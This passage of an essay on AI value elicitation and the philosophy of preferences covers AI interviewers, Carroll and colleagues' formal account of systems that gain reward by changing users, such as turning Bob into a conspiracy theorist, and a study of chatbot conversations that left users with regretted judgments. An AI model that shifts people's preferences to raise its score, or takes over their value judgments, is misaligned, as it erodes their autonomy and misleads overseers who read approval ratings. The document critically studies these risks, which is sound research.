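The resulting graph had 85 values, 100 arrows between them, and only one small cycle in which each value was judged wiser than the last. Participants agreed, for example, that helping someone put her own understanding into words is wiser than giving her a list of different viewpoints. About 89% felt well represented by the process. The same share thought their own value was placed fairly, after seeing a neighbouring value that others had judged wiser and one they had judged less wise.

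Klingefjord and colleagues also looked for signs that the rankings favored values held by people with relevant experience. In 60 of the conversations about abortion, the participant said that she had had one or considered it. The value these women expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly when ranked by direct votes. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because it concerns a single value that came up in only 22% of those conversations.

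The stories are the weakest part of the method. GPT-4 wrote them to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and a good writer can usually make the opposite change look just as wise. In one story, the father who stays late at the office stops counting his hours at home and starts noticing whether he listens to his children when he is there. In another, a man who prides himself on ten minutes of perfect attention realises that his children just wanted him in the house. Both men seem to have learned something. If participants read both stories and approved of both changes, their approval would depend more on the storytelling than on the values.

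Reversed stories would therefore make a good control, like the reversed axioms in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the stories may carry GPT-4's biases and that more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway people. They would like to replace the stories with real changes of mind from users' conversations. Participants also judged somebody else's change of values, so their agreement that the person in the story became wiser doesn't show that they would give up their own value for that person's.

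### Finding a preference or making one

The main objection to both projects is that the interviewer may create the preference it records, mostly in ways that have nothing to do with AI. Suggesting a consideration puts it in a person's mind. Asking for reasons can shift her towards whatever is easiest to explain, as it did for the women who chose posters. She may also accept the interviewer's fluent write-up of her answer because it sounds right. People in choice blindness experiments defended answers they had never given, so the 89% who felt well represented may include some who first encountered their value when they read it on the card.

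Typed conversation may add a bias of its own. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, argue that text makes it hard to express values people act on without stating them, and that users fall back on preferences that are easier to put into words. In their workshops, 12 people who used language models for research first kept a diary of moments when a reply seemed wrong, then worked with pictures and pieces of interface as well as words. A diary seems a sensible place to begin because it records what bothered people before anyone asked them a question, but such a small study can't show that diaries get closer to what people value.

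Defenders of reflective interviews can reply that people often had no fully formed preference to distort. Participants don't come to a study with settled views on whether a blue character should pick up garbage before apples. Blair and colleagues cite a long line of research on how people construct preferences when they face an unfamiliar choice, and even a questionnaire without suggestions requires them to do this. An interviewer's suggestion may also help someone recognise what she already cared about, just as learning the doctrine of double effect might help someone explain judgments about trolley problems that she could not explain before.

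This reply is right about unfamiliar cases, but it leaves open how much of the result comes from the person rather than the interviewer. One could test this by mentioning garbage to half the participants in the orchard study and waiting one's turn to the other half. If both groups gave a similar range of definitions, the suggestions would have worked as reminders, but if each group adopted whatever it had heard, the interviewer would have supplied the content. The objection is also much stronger for matters a person has lived with for years. The father already has plenty of preferences about his evenings, and an interviewer can distort them.

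### When a system gains by changing people

An interviewer can influence people even without an incentive to, but the danger grows if developers train it on a score that improves when people change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) sets out this problem mathematically. In standard reinforcement learning, one fixed reward function R scores every action the system takes. In the paper's version, the score also depends on the person's state of mind, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and moods. At each step the system takes an action a in a situation s, and the action can change both s and θ. The same action may score differently under different states of mind, so someone has to decide which state of mind counts.

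In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. In his natural state Bob hates this and scores it at −100. But seeing such material turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores it at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his natural state. Suppose that leaving him alone scores zero, and that Bob's state of mind at each step determines the score for that step. Over H steps, showing him conspiracy theories every time gives

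−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

This is negative for one step, zero for two and positive from three onwards. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he objected at the start. Carroll and colleagues point out that recommender systems trained on clicks over time have roughly this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

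They compare eight ways of choosing whose judgment counts. Starting with Bob in his natural state, these lead to the following results:

| Whose judgment counts | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each moment | The system converts him if it plans three or more steps ahead | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Bob as he is at the end | It converts him even if it plans one step ahead | Ignores everything he wanted earlier |
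| Bob as he was at the start | It leaves him alone | Would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he had started as one |
| Bob as he would have become without the system | It leaves him alone | Gives up on helping people develop further |
| Bob at each moment, if his preferences develop as they would have without the system | It leaves him alone | May allow the system to do almost nothing |
| Bob now, ignoring the future | It leaves him alone | Favours quick rewards, such as clickbait |
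| One version of Bob, chosen in advance | It depends on the version | Somebody has to choose |
| Every possible Bob, none of whom may be worse off than without the system | It leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

Respecting a person's initial wishes can also go wrong. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has a great ambition to be a poet. If his AI assistant encourages him, he will become one and hate it. An assistant that serves his initial wishes will keep him writing poems, however miserable he later is.

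The mathematics does not determine which influence is acceptable. Bob's numbers would equally describe a girl who dreads her piano lessons until taking them makes her love them, and many people would approve of her teacher. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a different story with the same structure can make the influence look desirable. Their examples are deliberately simple and assume that the system knows exactly how people will change. They think this strengthens their conclusion, because the problem remains even with perfect information.

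Blair and colleagues' test belongs in the second row of the table, because its score depended on participants' views at the end of the dialogue. This did no harm in their study, since nobody trained the interviewer to improve the score. Such training would reward any method of making people predictable, and the simplest method would be to talk them into a crude rule. Someone who judges the blue character only by whether it stays in its own orchard is much easier to predict than someone who weighs seven features, and might also be quite happy with that rule.

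### Limits on how far a system may move someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that asking people about their preferences is already an intervention, and propose to govern the influence instead of trying to eliminate it. Their framework separates what the AI does from how it presents information, frames options and asks questions. The training determines the first, but designers and institutions choose the second, so they are responsible for its effects. The system may try to improve a person's well-being only within five limits:

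- It should keep conflict low between her immediate wants, her goals, her identity and her values.
- She should still endorse the course of events when she looks back on it.
- It should not move her preferences too far or too fast.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The third limit applies most directly to an interviewer. Kanwal and Tran compare a person's expected preferences under the system with those she would have had under some baseline, such as no system at all or, in education, a human tutor. They cap both the difference at any one time and its total over the whole period. The developer of an AI interviewer could estimate the difference by randomly assigning people to the interview or to a plain form with the same questions. Both groups would judge the same cases beforehand,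 immediately afterwards and some weeks later. The final judgments would show whether the interview had a lasting effect, but not whether the effect was an improvement.

The formula compares averages, so it can miss influences that cancel out. Suppose the father's preference for an evening at home would be 5 out of 10 without an interview. Opening the interview with his children moves it to 7, and opening with his work moves it to 3. If the program picks its opening at random, his expected preference is still 5 and the measured influence is zero, even though either opening moves him by two points. Comparing the whole range of outcomes, not just the average, would reveal this.

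Asking people afterward whether they endorse a change is also a weak safeguard on its own. After his conversion, Bob endorses what happened to him, as he does in the second row of Carroll and colleagues' table. Kanwal and Tran's limit therefore protects people only in combination with the other limits, here those on factual error and the amount of change. Requiring low conflict among a person's preferences creates a different problem. The woman with the three boxes of ornaments examined her conflicting preferences and kept them, but a system bound by this requirement would have a reason to keep trying to change them.

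Kanwal and Tran present this as a starting point and have not tested it. They leave open how to measure each quantity, where to set the limits and which baseline to use. They also concede that how a person would have developed undisturbed is a poor baseline if that development includes addiction or violence. Their evidence that AI shapes preferences comes mostly from social media and recommender systems. In one experiment, Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw in their feeds, and the emotions those users expressed shifted. Changing what people see is different from asking them questions, so such results are weak evidence of how far an interviewer can change someone's preferences.

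### What users hand over to a chatbot

Most people who discuss their values with a chatbot do so in ordinary conversation rather than in an interview. They might ask, for example, whether they were wrong to shout at their sister. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful exchanges of this kind in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Language models classified the conversations so that nobody had to read users' private messages.

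The researchers call an interaction disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, leads her to value judgments that are not authentically hers, or leads her to act against her values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so they mainly measured the potential for such effects. For value judgments, they looked at how much of the judging the user left to Claude. Occasionally asking for its opinion counts as mild. Regularly asking it to decide what is right, or whether the user is a good person, counts as moderate. Saying that she trusts only Claude's ethical guidance counts as severe.

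According to a summary of the study by Anthropic, about 1 in 70 conversations were mild on this scale, 1 in 210 moderate and 1 in 2,100 severe. Sharma and colleagues use the example of a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, which at the severe rate would have about 48,000 severe cases daily. In typical examples, Claude called someone's partner "toxic" or told the user what to put first in a relationship. Users had usually asked for these verdicts and seldom argued with them.

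The rates are approximate. More than 95% of the classifications fell within one level of a human rater's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation mild would fail only on the severe ones. The study also covers only Claude's consumer users.

Sharma and colleagues then looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, and found evidence of distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations, or roughly 270. Many of these users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and came back regretting it. They said things like "it wasn't me", or that they should have listened to their intuition. The researchers detected no distorted value judgments in the same sample.

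That result is hard to interpret because the researchers recognised distorted values and actions mainly by regret or resentment, a method that finds only people who came to reject what happened and then told Claude about it. It can't distinguish a woman who had thoroughly adopted Claude's view of her marriage from one whom Claude had helped to see it clearly, since neither would express regret. Regret about a message is also easier to notice than regret about a change in values, because a message has a date, a recipient and often an angry reply.

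The scale would also overlook much of what a values interviewer does, because the study measures how far people let an AI judge for them, not how far a conversation changes their own judgment. It places a conversation in the lowest category if the AI helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives without imposing a judgment. Blair and colleagues' system did roughly that, and some of its users still changed their idea of respect.

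Developers cannot rely on users' approval to detect the problem. In a separate set of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more thumbs-up than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that a user had actually made a distorted value judgment or acted against her values. People who rate conversations are not typical users, but the contrast suggests that some of them liked the advice until they experienced its effects. Moderate and severe cases also became more common in these rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not determine why.

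Training on quick ratings could make this worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that stands in for human raters during training. It was meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes gave the higher score to the more disempowering of two replies. Developers could ask users for a second rating after they have acted on the advice, which would catch some of the messages they regret. It would miss others, because users who had taken on false beliefs and apparently acted on them still rated their conversations favourably.

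## Which of a person's existing attitudes should count

A woman sends her sister a message drafted by a chatbot and regrets it the next day. Anyone who calls the message a mistake is giving her regret more weight than her earlier wish to send it. Questioning can reveal such conflicts, but someone still has to decide which attitude should count. Philosophers and economists have proposed several criteria: what the person endorses, what she does, where her preference came from, what she confirms after seeing the conflict, and what remains once her mistakes are removed. These criteria lead to different conclusions about the father who stays late at the office.

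### What he wants to want

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people differ from other creatures in having desires about their own desires. Lecture notes from Pomona College define his terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire, and a second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt's example of someone with a second-order desire but no second-order volition is a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' craving so that he can understand it, but does not want to take the drug.

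An addict who takes the drug while wishing he could resist his craving can say that "a force other than his own" moves him. Another addict with the same craving may never have asked himself whether he wants to resist it. Both take the drug, but only the first has a preference against taking it that we could put ahead of his craving.

The best argument for going by endorsement is that it distinguishes weak-willed decisions from eccentric ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* explains that we may not want to honour a decision someone makes against her own better judgment, but we do want to protect a decision that fits her values, even if we would have chosen differently. Endorsement lets us make this distinction without judging whether her values are good.

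The father wishes he did not feel relieved when work keeps him late. That wish is only a second-order desire. He might have it because the relief makes him feel guilty, and still want to stay at his desk. A questioner should ask which desire he wants to act on at five o'clock. If he says the desire to go home, then by this criterion he prefers going home, even if he seldom does.

A man who works long hours may say he would rather be with his children just because that is the respectable answer. *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* quotes the economist Bryan Caplan on a man who loses his wife and children because he drinks. Even if the drinker really does prefer alcohol to his family, he has a reason to say he was a fool, because people pity a repentant drunk and are horrified by an unrepentant one, and he can go on drinking either way. The first man's answer likewise gets him sympathy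 for his long hours.

Alexander answers that people also fight their habits when nobody is watching. He has tried methods against procrastination without telling anyone, and dieters who are alone either avoid cupcakes or feel guilty about eating them. This is good evidence against a deliberate lie, but weaker evidence against Caplan's suspicion as a whole, since Alexander accepts that people who want to fool others begin by fooling themselves. Caplan also points to the low demand for Stickk, a service that helps people commit to their goals. Alexander replies that whatever stops people from pursuing a goal could also stop them from signing up.

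Endorsement works worst as a test of which attitudes should count when it goes against the person's own interests. A woman whose family taught her that ambition is unbecoming may want to apply for a promotion but wish she didn't want to. On Frankfurt's account, the wish is what counts, because the causes of higher-order desires are irrelevant. Critics have objected that, for the same reason, the account doesn't distinguish a self-governing person from one whose second-order desires came from a hypnotist.

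### What he does

The main reason to trust actions as evidence of what people prefer is that acting usually requires them to give something up, while stating a preference does not. By this criterion, a father who gives up evenings at home to work at the office prefers the office, even if he says he would rather be at home.

His choices also depend on what he believes. If he thinks his manager notices who leaves first, working late may show only that he wants to keep his job. *A Critique of Hausman’s Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory* argues that choices would not reveal preferences even if we could take a person's beliefs as given.

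Compulsions are the hardest case. Readers of Alexander's post discussed Caplan's claim that someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder who washes his hands repeatedly could stop at gunpoint, and so must prefer washing. One objection was that a man with a broken foot would also climb the stairs at gunpoint, yet nobody thinks he merely prefers the ground floor. A defender of Caplan suggested that the hand-washer has an unusually strong preference for certainty that his hands are clean. But a reader with the disorder described having to touch a red dish every time they went out the back door, for fear that a parent would die, while knowing that the dish could make no difference. An economist can write down a utility function that fits this behaviour, or any other consistent behaviour. Another reader objected that this standard would attribute a preference even to a willow leaning with the wind.

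One commenter rejected the idea that conscious and unconscious preferences compete. The commenter argued that speaking and acting are both behaviour, and that a person has one set of preferences, which he may satisfy best by saying one thing and doing another. The father's words make his wife less angry than she would be if he praised the silence of the office, and they make his friends think well of him. His behaviour as a whole may therefore reveal a preference for staying late while being known as a man who would rather not. This explanation is plausible and needs no hidden second self, but it doesn't help a friend decide whether to drag him out of the building at five, because the friend can support either what the father says or what he does, but not both.

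Another reader resolved the contradiction about homework by saying that he wants to have done it but doesn't want the experience of doing it. Similarly, the father may want to have been there while his children grew up but not want the noisy hour between six and seven. If so, his words and his conduct both accurately reflect what he wants, and he has to decide how many noisy hours he would accept in order to have been there.

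### Where the preference came from

Some preferences shrink, without a person intending it, to fit what she can get. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) calls these adaptive preferences and explains them with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. A woman whose family never let her go to school may say that she doesn't want to study. If we take her at her word, anyone who narrows a person's options can claim credit for her contentment afterwards. This is the best reason to look at where preferences come from. Elster did not object to people deliberately training themselves to want less, as the Stoics recommended.

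The difficulty is that every preference comes from somewhere. Pigliucci (2013), in *The problem with suspiciously formed desires*, supposes that he prefers classical symphonies to modern atonal music because he heard only the symphonies as a child, and he sees no need to reconsider. He is discussing a talk by the philosopher Adam Elga, who argued that a suspicious source is never in itself a reason to reassess a preference. It matters only if it reveals one of three faults:

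- The preference depends on a claim that now looks false.
- The stated preference goes against the person's real one.
- The preference is in tension with others that should prevail.

If you learn that an assassin has given you a desire to drink the glass of water on your desk, you should resist the desire because the water is probably poisoned. According to Elga, we generally mistrust suspicious sources because they often come with such faults.

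His list covers the fox, who has a false belief about the grapes, but it works less well for the woman who never went to school. She may know what studying is like and have no other wish that conflicts with her indifference to it. If so, none of Elga's grounds applies, even though her contentment is the kind that worried Elster. To use the second and third grounds, we must also already be able to tell which preference is real or ought to prevail.

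In John Christman's theory of autonomy, whether a desire is a person's own depends partly on how she acquired it, so a desire produced by brainwashing does not qualify. But people sometimes endorse a desire and resent how they got it. A man whose parents forced him to practise the violin may love playing and still think that they had no right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that a theory which merely lists bad influences does not explain why those influences are bad and others are not. One answer is that an influence disqualifies a preference if it takes away the person's ability to question her own attitudes, as indoctrination does but hearing symphonies as a child does not. Some philosophers hold the much stricter view that we do not govern ourselves at all if causes beyond our control fully determine what we do, which would leave few, if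 any, preferences to count.

The father's liking for the office may date from a year when evenings at home meant quarrels, and his ideal of family dinners may come from his own parents. He can still reconsider both, so their origins don't settle which should count. The origin of his liking for the office would matter more if he had begun to enjoy late evenings there only after a manager made it impossible to leave at five. One sign of an adaptive preference is that it fades when the missing option returns. He could test this with a month in which he is free to leave at five, though a habit might take longer than that to fade.

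### What he confirms after seeing the conflict

A questioner could avoid choosing between a person's words, deeds and history by pointing out the conflict to her and accepting what she confirms. Gilboa's test for irrational choices works this way. Its great advantage is that the decision stays with her. She can also confirm both sides, as the woman with the three boxes of ornaments did. The father's case stays undecided until someone asks him, and his own answer then settles it.

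Leonard Savage's change of mind shows how much can depend on which attitudes a person consults. Savage had made two conflicting choices in his own version of Allais's problem. He then asked himself whether he would give up an outright gift of $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of winning $2,500,000, decided that he would not, and brought his earlier choices into line with that answer. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) observe that Savage had added a third choice and used it to resolve the conflict because he felt surer about it. They see nothing wrong with this, but they also see no reason to think it led to the only correct answer.

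This criterion is weakest when circumstances have shaped the attitudes a person uses to confirm their preferences. The woman who never went to school might hear that she wants an education for her daughters but not for herself, and calmly confirm both. Bob, whom a recommender system turned into a conspiracy theorist, would confirm his new tastes. Even without manipulation, what a person confirms can depend on the setting. Given the same facts, the father might confirm at breakfast that he wants to come home and at five that he wants to stay.

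### What is left once his mistakes are gone

Preference purification, which corrects a person's errors before counting their preferences, appeals to many behavioural economists. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised it, describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Some choices do need this correction. In some energy markets, for example, suppliers sell an identical product under complicated tariffs, and many customers fail to find the cheapest. Concluding that these customers would prefer to pay less requires no theory of the self.

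Other inconsistencies contain no obvious error. In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug would typically sell it for $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. A gap that large is hard to defend, but it is even harder to say which figure is wrong. In another experiment, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They picked unhealthy snacks more often in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than just after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. Hunger explains the difference, but it doesn't show whether a worker should get the healthy snack or the unhealthy one.

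Infante and colleagues imagine a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit from a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but never reasons badly, has perfect self-control and knows every relevant fact, including exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and if the facts do not settle which is worth more to him, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. SuperReasoner's choices may therefore depend on the display as much as Joe's do.

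Infante and colleagues argue that economists who expect a single, settled ranking to appear once a person's errors are removed are assuming an "inner rational agent" trapped in a faulty psychological shell. They object that psychology gives us no reason to expect such a ranking. Theories that divide the mind into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one don't give us a reason either, because the slow system may have evolved to assist the fast one and may be unable to rank everything by itself. If we insisted that a truly rational person must always have a ranking, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, and it would be odd to call the result Joe's real preference.

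A medical proposal shows what purification can look like in practice. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker consider a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using survey answers that contradict one another. They fit a model in which the patient treats a probability p as if it were a different number, w(p), and then correct the answers by replacing w(p) with p. In this model, a person can show Allais's pattern only if

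w(1) − w(0.99) > w(0.11) − w(0.10)

The Allais pattern requires the step from a 99% chance to certainty to feel bigger than the step from 10% to 11%. After the correction both steps equal 0.01, so the pattern disappears. But Infante and colleagues ask what mistake the patient made. People who face Allais's problem know the probabilities because the experimenter has told them, and none of them thinks that 1% is really some other number. Infante and colleagues accept that a doctor might still use the method to get a workable answer out of messy data, as long as nobody claims to have discovered what the patient wanted all along.

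The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends purification in some cases, replied that it needs no inner agent. He argued that if Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, we can conclude that he prefers fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answered in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) with a Joe who also cares about small pleasures and thinks that a person can be too strict about resolutions. His regrets depend on the setting, as his choices do. He regrets the cake when he looks in a mirror, but if he had brought too little money to the cafeteria to buy cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit.

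Hausman seems right about some people but not others. A man who regrets every binge, hungry or not, and never regrets having resisted one has made his preference fairly clear, but Infante and colleagues' Joe has not. A questioner can tell these cases apart by asking people, in more than one setting, whether they regret giving in and whether they regret resisting.

Other defenders of purification drop the idea of a psychological process and look for the version of the person who has consistent attitudes and is most similar to the actual person. This avoids the objection about inner agents, but more than one version may be equally similar. Joe could become consistent by giving up the cake or by giving up his intention to be healthy, and each is a single change. We could break the tie by pointing out that health is usually good for people. That is a sensible thing to say to Joe, but we would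 then be choosing based on our own view of what is good for him.

Purifying the father's preferences begins with his beliefs. Perhaps he wrongly thinks that his manager counts his hours, or that his children would rather be on their phones. Everyone can agree to correct such errors, and he may then start going home. If he knows the facts and still stays at work, the remaining possible mistake is a lack of self-control. But we can call it that only if we have already decided that he really wants to leave.

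### Choosing between the criteria

The person endorses working from home, but their behaviour suggests that they prefer the office. Anyone who gives more weight to the endorsement or to the behaviour needs to justify that preference too.

Frankfurt faced this problem early. If a second-order desire has authority over a first-order one, perhaps a third-order desire should have authority over the second, and so on without end. He first said that a person could stop the series by making a "decisive commitment". The philosopher Gary Watson called this arbitrary, and Frankfurt later conceded that the idea had been "terribly obscure", as Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. He then argued that a person can reasonably stop when she has no reservations and sees no reason to deliberate further, much as someone checking a sum stops once she is sure of the total. The Stanford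 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* reports that he later appealed to her satisfaction with her motives, meaning that she feels no "restlessness or resistance" towards them.

These answers explain why people stop asking, but they explain less well why the stopping point deserves authority. A sum has a correct total whether or not the person checking it feels sure, and someone under hypnosis may feel no restlessness. Critics also point out that if the series stops, it stops at an attitude the person has not endorsed from a higher level. Armstrong's scheme has the same gap, because nothing judges its top level of meta-preferences.

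We might let the father choose the criterion himself. Suppose he endorses the view that people should go by what he endorses. But suppose also that when he plans a holiday, he ignores what he likes to say about museums and repeats what he did last year. If we go by his behaviour, then, he has chosen behaviour as the criterion. Each criterion supports itself, so letting him choose doesn't settle which one to use.

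A more useful test is whether the father's meta-preference stays the same when the preference it judges changes. Many smokers who are trying to quit will agree, in the middle of a craving, that the craving should not count. Their wish to disregard it persists as cravings come and go, so a friend can safely act on that wish. The father may likewise say at five o'clock, while enjoying the quiet, "Don't listen to me now. Go by what I told you at breakfast." If he does, anyone helping him can follow that meta-preference without pursuing the regress further.

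Joe, by contrast, thinks at the mirror that resolutions should win, and in the cafeteria that life needs some spontaneity. One advocate of purification suggested asking him which setting best represents his true self. Infante and colleagues reply that his idea of his true self probably depends on the setting too. If he were then asked which idea of his true self he prefers, that answer could also depend on the setting.

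Meta-preferences can therefore settle a conflict for some people but not for others, and a questioner can find out only by asking each person in both settings. A member of a sect may give the same answer in every mood, so a steady answer doesn't prove that she reached it independently. If there is evidence that someone has taken away her ability to question the sect, the sect's influence is a reason to doubt even her steadiest answer.

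### Leaving a conflict unresolved

A person's second-order desires can conflict. Levine, in *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?*, gives the example of someone who wishes he were more conservative and also wishes he were more radical. Frankfurt writes that if such a conflict stops a person from siding with any of his desires, it "destroys him as a person" and leaves him a "helpless bystander" to whatever moves him.

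That may be true of extreme cases, but many people have divided wishes and still carry on with their lives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies to Frankfurt's ideal of wholeheartedness. Edwina Barvosa-Carter argues that ambivalence is unavoidable in many decisions, especially for mixed-race people who have inherited conflicting values and traditions, and Marina Oshana makes a similar point about life in a racist society. A daughter of immigrants may want both to live near her parents, as their customs require, and to live as her friends do. She could become consistent by ceasing to care about one of these, but she would lose something she values and might learn nothing new about herself.

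The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel offer a rule that tolerates such gaps. They count a person's preference between two options only if it holds in every setting, and they tell the planner "to live with whatever ambiguity remains". The father would go home for a birthday and stay at work if the company's servers failed, whether he was asked at breakfast or at five. His wife can therefore hold him to the birthdays. His answers about an ordinary Thursday differ, so he and his wife can accept that he has no settled view about it.

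Infante and colleagues call this rule "rather unhelpful" because it may leave many options unranked. Bernheim and Rangel suggest discarding choices made when a person could not focus or think properly. That would rank some of the remaining options, but it would again require deciding what counts as an error. The father still has to decide where to be on Thursday. He and his wife can agree to alternate, though he would still have no preference.

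### What a dealer can prove

A common objection to leaving conflicts unresolved is that they cost money. The stamp collector, for example, paid thirty cents to end up with the stamp she already had. The father could lose money in the same way without a dealer. If he pays €5 each morning to book a taxi home for five o'clock and €5 each afternoon to cancel it, he spends €50 in a five-day week and never leaves early.

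This does show that something is wrong. At breakfast and at five, the father would rather spend the evening at the office with his €10 than without it, so he is doing badly by a standard he accepts at both times. But he could save the money either by no longer booking the taxi or by getting into it, so the loss doesn't show which preference he should give up.

He could even keep both preferences and refuse to pay for changes of plan. Infante and colleagues mention a more extreme case, a person who never exchanges anything she has for anything else. No dealer can exploit her, but her preferences are still incoherent, because no single ranking of the goods explains why she keeps the mug if she starts with the mug and the money if she starts with the money.

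The stamp collector could also dispute what losing thirty cents proves, since she thought every swap worth its price. The argument against her relies on another of her preferences, which is to have the first stamp and the thirty cents rather than the first stamp alone. Most people would give that preference priority, because paying to end up with the same stamp seems pointless. That judgment is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the arithmetic, so she has to make it herself.

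Having no preference at all between two options carries a smaller risk. Suppose the father would rather be home by five than by six, but cannot rank an evening at the office against either. A colleague asks him to swap home at five for the office, and he agrees. Later someone offers him home at six instead of the office, and he agrees again. Neither swap seemed to make him worse off, but he now gets home an hour later than he could have. He can prevent this by refusing any swap that would leave him with something worse than an option he has already given up, and he can follow that rule for years without deciding whether he prefers the office or home.

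## Whether an idealized self can set the standard

The father who stays late at the office could refuse bad swaps for years without learning how he wants to spend a Thursday evening. A friend might tell him to consider what he would want if he knew how his children would remember these years and had time to think it over. Many philosophers define what is good for a person in roughly this way, by her idealized preferences, which are what she would want under better conditions.

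Idealization is attractive because it can correct ordinary mistakes. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are badly matched. Correcting her error would be enough, but idealizing often goes further and gives people experiences, arguments and abilities they never had. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists eight cases that seem to call for idealization. In one, a man wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot that feels nothing. In another, someone is about to buy a grand piano, but would give the money to a malaria charity if he vividly imagined the lives it would save. Carlsmith points out that only the robot's owner is making a plain mistake about how to get what he wants. The piano buyer already knows the facts. Anyone who calls his purchase a mistake is giving more weight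 to what he would want while imagining those lives than to what he wants in the shop.

### Who the better judge is

Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) stays closest to the actual person. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind at the right moments. She uses only facts available in her own day, and nobody may influence her with rewards or loaded words. The father would picture a Thursday at home many times, including the row over homework and how old his daughter will be next year. His desire for the office would count as rational if it lasted and irrational if it faded. One difficulty is that Brandt counts a fact as relevant if dwelling on it would change the desire. Picturing the digestion of every mouthful might stop someone enjoying dinner without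 showing her anything wrong with it.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, turns the better judge into an adviser. He imagines a version of an actual person, A, called A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind and circumstances and never errs in choosing means to ends. A+ considers what he would want A to want if he were in A's place. What A+ wants for himself is a poor guide, because he already knows everything and so doesn't want more information, while A may badly need it. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse, so his informed self would want him to want clear fluids.

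Railton holds that the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and tastes, not because the adviser wishes him to have them. The same facts explain the adviser's wishes. Railton compares the adviser to a fully informed person who gives an atomic decay a probability of one fifth because the physics makes it one fifth. Carlsmith's objections are aimed at philosophers who hold instead that the idealized attitudes themselves make things valuable.

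In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) sought a safe goal for a superintelligent machine. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is to get box B, even though he chose A. The machine would extrapolate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed together. It would count only the desires they wanted it to count. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing, Yudkowsky would exclude the desire to kill. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* restates the changes for one person as knowing more, considering more arguments, understanding themselves better, and perhaps having more self-control. It notes that self-control raises the question of which parts of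 a person should control the others.

"Coherent" refers to agreement among many people's volitions, but one person's extrapolations can also diverge. Yudkowsky uses three measures:

- Spread is how unpredictable the result is. If the father's extrapolations chose home 60 times in 100 and the office 40 times, the spread would be large.
- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when he would want the office whenever he was at home and home whenever he was at the office.
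- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to him as he is now.

Where the extrapolations diverge, the machine should leave options open and wait for people to decide. If the result is too chaotic, it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or else shut down, rather than guess. Yudkowsky also gives warnings more weight than instructions. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand. That is a poor reason to fill today's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason not to destroy existing cheesecakes.

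Yudkowsky had doubts about these rules before he finished the paper, because he thought requiring broad agreement might make it too hard for people to replace the machine's starting program with a better one. He also accepts that different starting programs might lead to different endpoints, each the best by its own standard, and doesn't mind which one people reach as long as it is a nice place to live. But then something other than those standards has to determine what counts as nice.

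### Whether one mind can compare whole lives

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that defining a person's good by her fully informed preferences is "unworkable". One of his arguments runs roughly as follows:

1. To set the standard, the adviser must be able to rank every life the person could lead.
2. Some lives can be judged only by someone who has lived them.
3. Living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.
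4. So the adviser cannot live them all in turn and carry the memories along.
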